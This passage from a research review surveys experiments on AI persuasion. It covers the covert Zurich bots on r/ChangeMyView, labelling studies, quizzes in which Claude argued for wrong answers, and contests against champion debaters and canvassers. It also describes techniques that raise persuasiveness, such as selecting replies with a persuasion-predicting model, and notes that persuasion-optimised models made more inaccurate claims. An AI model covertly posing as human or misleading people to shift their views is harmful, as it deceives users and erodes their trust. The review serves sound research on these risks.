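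Dominique Sprumont, who heads a research ethics commission in the Swiss canton of Vaud, objected most to the researchers deliberately breaking rules that users' trust depended on. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University worried that people might stop debating in good faith on the forum afterwards if they suspected they were talking to bots. A few hundred deceptive comments can make users doubt all the others, although the researchers had called their 10 to 15 posts a day negligible compared with the forum's 7,000.

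### Whether the experiment needed secrecy

Other experiments have tested whether a text is less persuasive when people know it comes from AI. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o about one of four policies. The message was labeled as written by an AI, labeled as written by a human expert, or left unlabeled. The messages raised support for the policies by 9.74 points on average. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points (interval −1.73 to 1.96), so any loss of persuasiveness was small.

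In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested conversations with 1,500 UK adults. A chatbot changed views by 12.6 points without disclosure and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. The effect fell to 6.3 points when participants also saw the chatbot's instructions, including those to persuade them and to hide that goal.

These results suggest that an AI label alone would not have ruined the Reddit experiment, though a full explanation might have. But disclosing the aim to persuade would probably matter less on r/ChangeMyView than in an ordinary chat. The subreddit's rules require every direct reply to challenge the poster's view, so users already know that commenters want to persuade them.

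However, the evidence from surveys may not carry over to a forum. Nearly everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study knew they were talking to an AI, even without a label, and the researchers caution that their results do not settle the question for social media feeds. Labels can also fail because people overlook them. In *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings*, Hedrih (2026) reports that in a German experiment on nutrition advice, only about 42% of those who read the AI-labelled text noticed any mention of a source.

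Some people also dislike AI authors. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which readers judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI instead of a human. Judging an argument less persuasive is different from being less persuaded by it, but deltas are awarded publicly, and someone persuaded by a bot might still refuse to give it one. Labelling the AI comments in the Reddit experiment could therefore have led to fewer deltas even if the comments changed just as many minds.

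Researchers can also study covert persuasion without entering an existing community. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 participants to different chatbots, one of which covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Over eight weeks this shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. The study tested a personal chatbot, so it is weak evidence of how strangers' comments work on a forum, but it does show that covert persuasion is not always more powerful than open persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used recruited participants to compare AI with skilled humans.

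OpenAI had already used r/ChangeMyView without posting on it. It had its models reply to archived posts and asked human evaluators to rate these replies alongside those of real users. In its January 2025 safety report on o3-mini, OpenAI placed GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini at roughly the 80th to 90th percentile of humans, meaning that a random reply from one of these models had about an 80% to 90% chance of being rated more persuasive than a random human reply. The Zurich team's 99th percentile is a different measure, because it ranks the AI's delta rate against the rates of individual users.

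The moderators cited OpenAI's approach as proof that researchers could use the forum without experimenting on unwitting people. This approach avoids the ethical problem, but the evaluators judged replies to someone else's opinion, so their ratings cannot show whether the original poster would have changed their mind.

On 15 April 2025, eleven days before the moderators went public, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, the policy for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. The company had narrowed the framework to severe harms, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would handle persuasion in other ways, including by restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying and by investigating covert influence operations.

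## Large dialogue experiments and tests against expert persuaders (2025–2026)

Personalized GPT-4 beat human debaters and the Zurich bots outscored Reddit users, but neither group of people earned money for changing minds. From 2025, researchers paid human persuaders for results, and later recruited people with proven skill.

### Paid persuaders in a quiz

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 online workers a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question. During the quiz, 354 workers chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 354 chatted with a human persuader and 180 worked alone. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers. Human persuaders earned money when their partner chose the answer the persuader had been told to promote, which was right or wrong at random. The study is often cited as Schoenegger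 et al., after its former first author.

The compliance rate is the share of answers that matched the persuader's side.

| Persuader's side | Claude | Paid humans | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | 3.5 points (0.8 to 6.1) |
| Wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | 10.3 points (5.9 to 14.8) |
| Both | 67.5% | 59.9% | 7.6 points (4.7 to 10.6) |

These rates overstate persuasion, because many people would have chosen the same answer anyway. Those who worked alone got 70.2% right. When the persuader argued for wrong answers, accuracy fell to 55.1% with Claude and 62.4% with humans, so Claude lowered it by about twice as much. When the persuader argued for right answers, accuracy rose to 82.4% with Claude and 78.0% with humans.

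The money does not seem to have bought much effort. Human persuaders wrote an average of 14 words per chat, compared with Claude's 70.

Claude's lead also shrank during the quiz, starting at about 13 points and falling by about 1 point per question, mainly because people became less willing to follow Claude towards wrong answers. A single conversation may therefore overstate how far a deceptive model can mislead someone who deals with it repeatedly. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 had a compliance rate of 62.6%, against 59.3% for the first study's human persuaders on the same types of question. The difference was not significant, but DeepSeek was significantly better at promoting wrong answers.

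### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, compared ways of making a chatbot more persuasive but did not include human persuaders. In three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, they had 19 models try to persuade UK adults on 707 political issues. The experiments produced 76,977 responses. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, puts the number of participants at more than 42,000.

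Talking to a model changed people's views more than reading a 200-word message by the same model: 41% more for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5. The table shows what else made the models more persuasive.

| Change | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.59 points |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o (March 2025 instead of August 2024) | 3.50 points |
| Selecting the most promising reply, open models | 2.32 points |
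| Selecting the most promising reply, commercial models | 0.63 points |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 points |
| Personalization | 0.43 points |

The gain from scale is smaller than the 2.9 points per tenfold increase in the earlier study of single messages, but that study measured scale in parameters instead of computation. The two versions of GPT-4o were the same size, but their persuasiveness differed by more than the 3.19 points that the new curve predicts for a hundredfold increase in computation.

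Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's view. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This kind of post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%. It raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate successful conversations had no significant effect on persuasiveness.

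The researchers also tested eight prompts. Asking the model to use facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.60 points, 27% more than the 8.34 points from simply asking it to be as persuasive as it could. Two techniques from human campaigning, "deep canvassing" and reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the simple request.

Earlier, smaller studies had produced conflicting results on personalization. Here the models received participants' initial views and their reasons for them, and in some versions nine further facts, such as age and party. No personalization method added more than 1 point. The benefit is probably real, since its confidence interval (0.22 to 0.64 points) excludes zero, but it is much smaller than the gain from a good prompt.

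More persuasive models tended to be less accurate. An automated fact-checker, which agreed well with professionals, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when it was prompted for facts, compared with 78% under other prompts. Telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive, so false claims seem to have been a by-product of making more claims.

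### Conversations during election campaigns

A team led by Hause Lin tested chatbots during election campaigns. Before the 2024 US presidential election, more than 2,000 people talked for about six minutes with a bot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris bot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. That is about four times the average effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*, Harris supporters moved just over 2 points towards Trump, and the average shift before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland was about ten points.

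These are changes in how people rated candidates, not in how they voted, and the advertisements came from other studies in other years. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared chatbots and advertisements directly in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, using experiments on political issues with 19,145 participants. Seven recent models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. Neither study shows how the models would do against a skilled person in conversation, because an advertisement can't answer questions.

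### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with expert human persuaders. Across four experiments, 6,923 participants had 18,978 text conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic. The AI persuaders were six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They were instructed to argue from information, the instruction that had worked best in the 2025 experiments.

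| Human persuaders | Humans' effect | AI's lead (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 points (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 87 laypeople selected by tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points (4.1 to 7.1) |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points (3.1 to 6.1) |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points (4.3 to 7.5) |

The AI's own effect was about 12.9 points, which is 2.7 times the random laypeople's effect but only 1.6 times the debaters'.

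The random laypeople earned £12 an hour, with a £10 bonus for the top tenth. The selected laypeople were roughly the best tenth of 1,154 people in a four-round persuasion tournament. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten issues, did about eight hours of paid research and practised on real participants. Selected laypeople and debaters competed for prizes of up to £1,000 and also earned about £8 per conversation, depending on how they did against the AI. The canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations, earned £140 an hour, got a week's notice of the issues and could win the same prizes.

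Among participants who had at first opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders.

No individual human did better than the AI either. In the first two experiments, the highest estimate for any one person was 9.9 points, 4.0 below the AI's. But each debater had only about 18 conversations in the first experiment, and the statistical method pulls uncertain individual scores towards the group average. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were nominally above the AI's, far fewer than the roughly 16 that Hackenburg and colleagues would expect by chance. The data therefore show no sign of a human who could match the AI, but they don't rule out a rare exception.

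### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations.

After coaching, the human persuaders wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more fact-checkable claims. Their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, but the increase was not statistically significant (interval −0.5 to 2.5). The AI still led by 4.1 points, compared with 6.0 before coaching. The 6.0 differs from the 4.6 in the table because this analysis estimates the AI's effect separately for each experiment.

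The researchers then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and message length. Debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

Even then, the amounts of text were not quite equal. The limited AI's conversations averaged 6.4 turns, or about 350 words, while the coached debaters' averaged 4.7 turns, or about 280 words. The unlimited AI wrote about 1,900 words. So the AI won by producing far more argument in the same time, and there is no evidence that it argued better per word than the debaters.

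This makes the chat rules more important. Human persuaders could not paste text or type while waiting for a reply. The ban on pasting kept AI-written text out of the humans' messages, but it also stopped them from using prepared answers, which a real campaigner might use. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that this may have slowed the humans.

### The number of claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's extra text worked because it contained more fact-checkable claims. The unlimited AI made about 37 per conversation and the limited AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. When the researchers limited the AI, participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points each, while ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by about half as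 much.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The limits changed the AI's speed and length as well as its number of claims, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the claims. Judging by the reported increase, the coached debaters made only about 4.6 claims per conversation, yet they tied with an AI that made 12. People may persuade more with each claim, or something besides claims may have helped them.

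*Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI conversations about conspiracy theories, gives another reason for caution. Depriving the AI of facts weakened its effect, but telling it to be brief did not detectably reduce its persuasiveness, even though its text fell from 1,226 words to 588 and its claims from 26.2 to 17.7. If claims explain the whole 4.2-point gap between the unlimited and limited AI, that drop in claims should reduce the effect by roughly 1.5 points. A loss that large is barely within the interval reported in *Just the Facts*.

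In the 2026 contests, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and the number of accurate claims predicted the results less well than the total number of claims. Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

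In Costello and colleagues' experiments on conspiracy theories, later corrections reversed the effect of talking to an AI that had argued for a theory. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to argue for one.

### Donations and lasting effects

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after the conversation. The 18 human persuaders came from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, was instructed to explain what individual donations achieve.

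Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3% of the bonus, or about 21p, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6% of the bonus. The gap was 14.7 points (interval 11.3 to 18.1). Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective, but that ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could have been from 1.5 to 11.6 points. The AI persuaded more people to give and got larger gifts from those who gave. But the money was a small windfall, and people may be harder to persuade when a donation comes out of their own bank account. Canvassers also normally talk to donors, and they may be less persuasive when they have to type.

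In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, and 2,782 re-rated their views, five to ten months after the conversation. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable, leaving the AI 1.5 points ahead. Participants in the fourth experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

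In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. About 14% remained in this later follow-up, so most of the change from a single political conversation seems to fade within a year. Nobody knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the change.

### Evidence for parity and small effects

The meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues found almost no difference between models and humans (Hedges' g = 0.02, interval −0.05 to 0.09). It covers 12 comparisons from seven studies. Its search ended on 22 May 2025, before any of the contests with expert persuaders. Seven of the comparisons used single messages, and five tested GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Two came from the vaccine study and measured only how effective the messages seemed.

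Nearly half of the 17,422 participants came from one dialogue study, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025). The human persuader in that study was a teacher in a three-minute video, according to PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy*. Results also differed across the pooled studies far more than chance would explain, so an average near zero does not mean that AI and humans were equally persuasive in each setting.

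Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the disagreement by adjusting for model, format and topic together. AI then did better relative to humans in dialogues than in single messages, which fits the later experiments. But in the same analysis, GPT-3 models outperformed GPT-4 models, which is hard to believe. The researchers warn that 12 results are too few for so many factors.

In a 2026 debate study, Llama 3.1 405B had a win rate of 51.2%, which also points towards parity. But the study measured debating quality rather than attitude change, and the model was two years old by then.

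The eight-week chatbot experiment by Kalla and colleagues raises a different doubt, about how often people would have such conversations. Covert persuasion moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, and one open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a question with two possible answers, so the 21 points do not mean that this conversation was more persuasive than those in the contests with experts. On a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 30, an effect of 0.36 would be about 11 points, similar to the effects in those contests.

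The covert chatbot's small effect may reflect a lack of opportunities to persuade more than weak arguments, but a chatbot outside an experiment would face the same problem. Kalla and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations.

Simon likewise argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching voters, a chatbot costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The saving is much smaller than you would expect from the low cost of generating text.

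Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that the experimental results have not carried over to the real world, even though any campaign or intelligence agency could use these models. This argument is weaker evidence than a field experiment, because a campaign that moved voters by a point or two would be hard to detect in an election result, and the people running a covert one would try to hide it.
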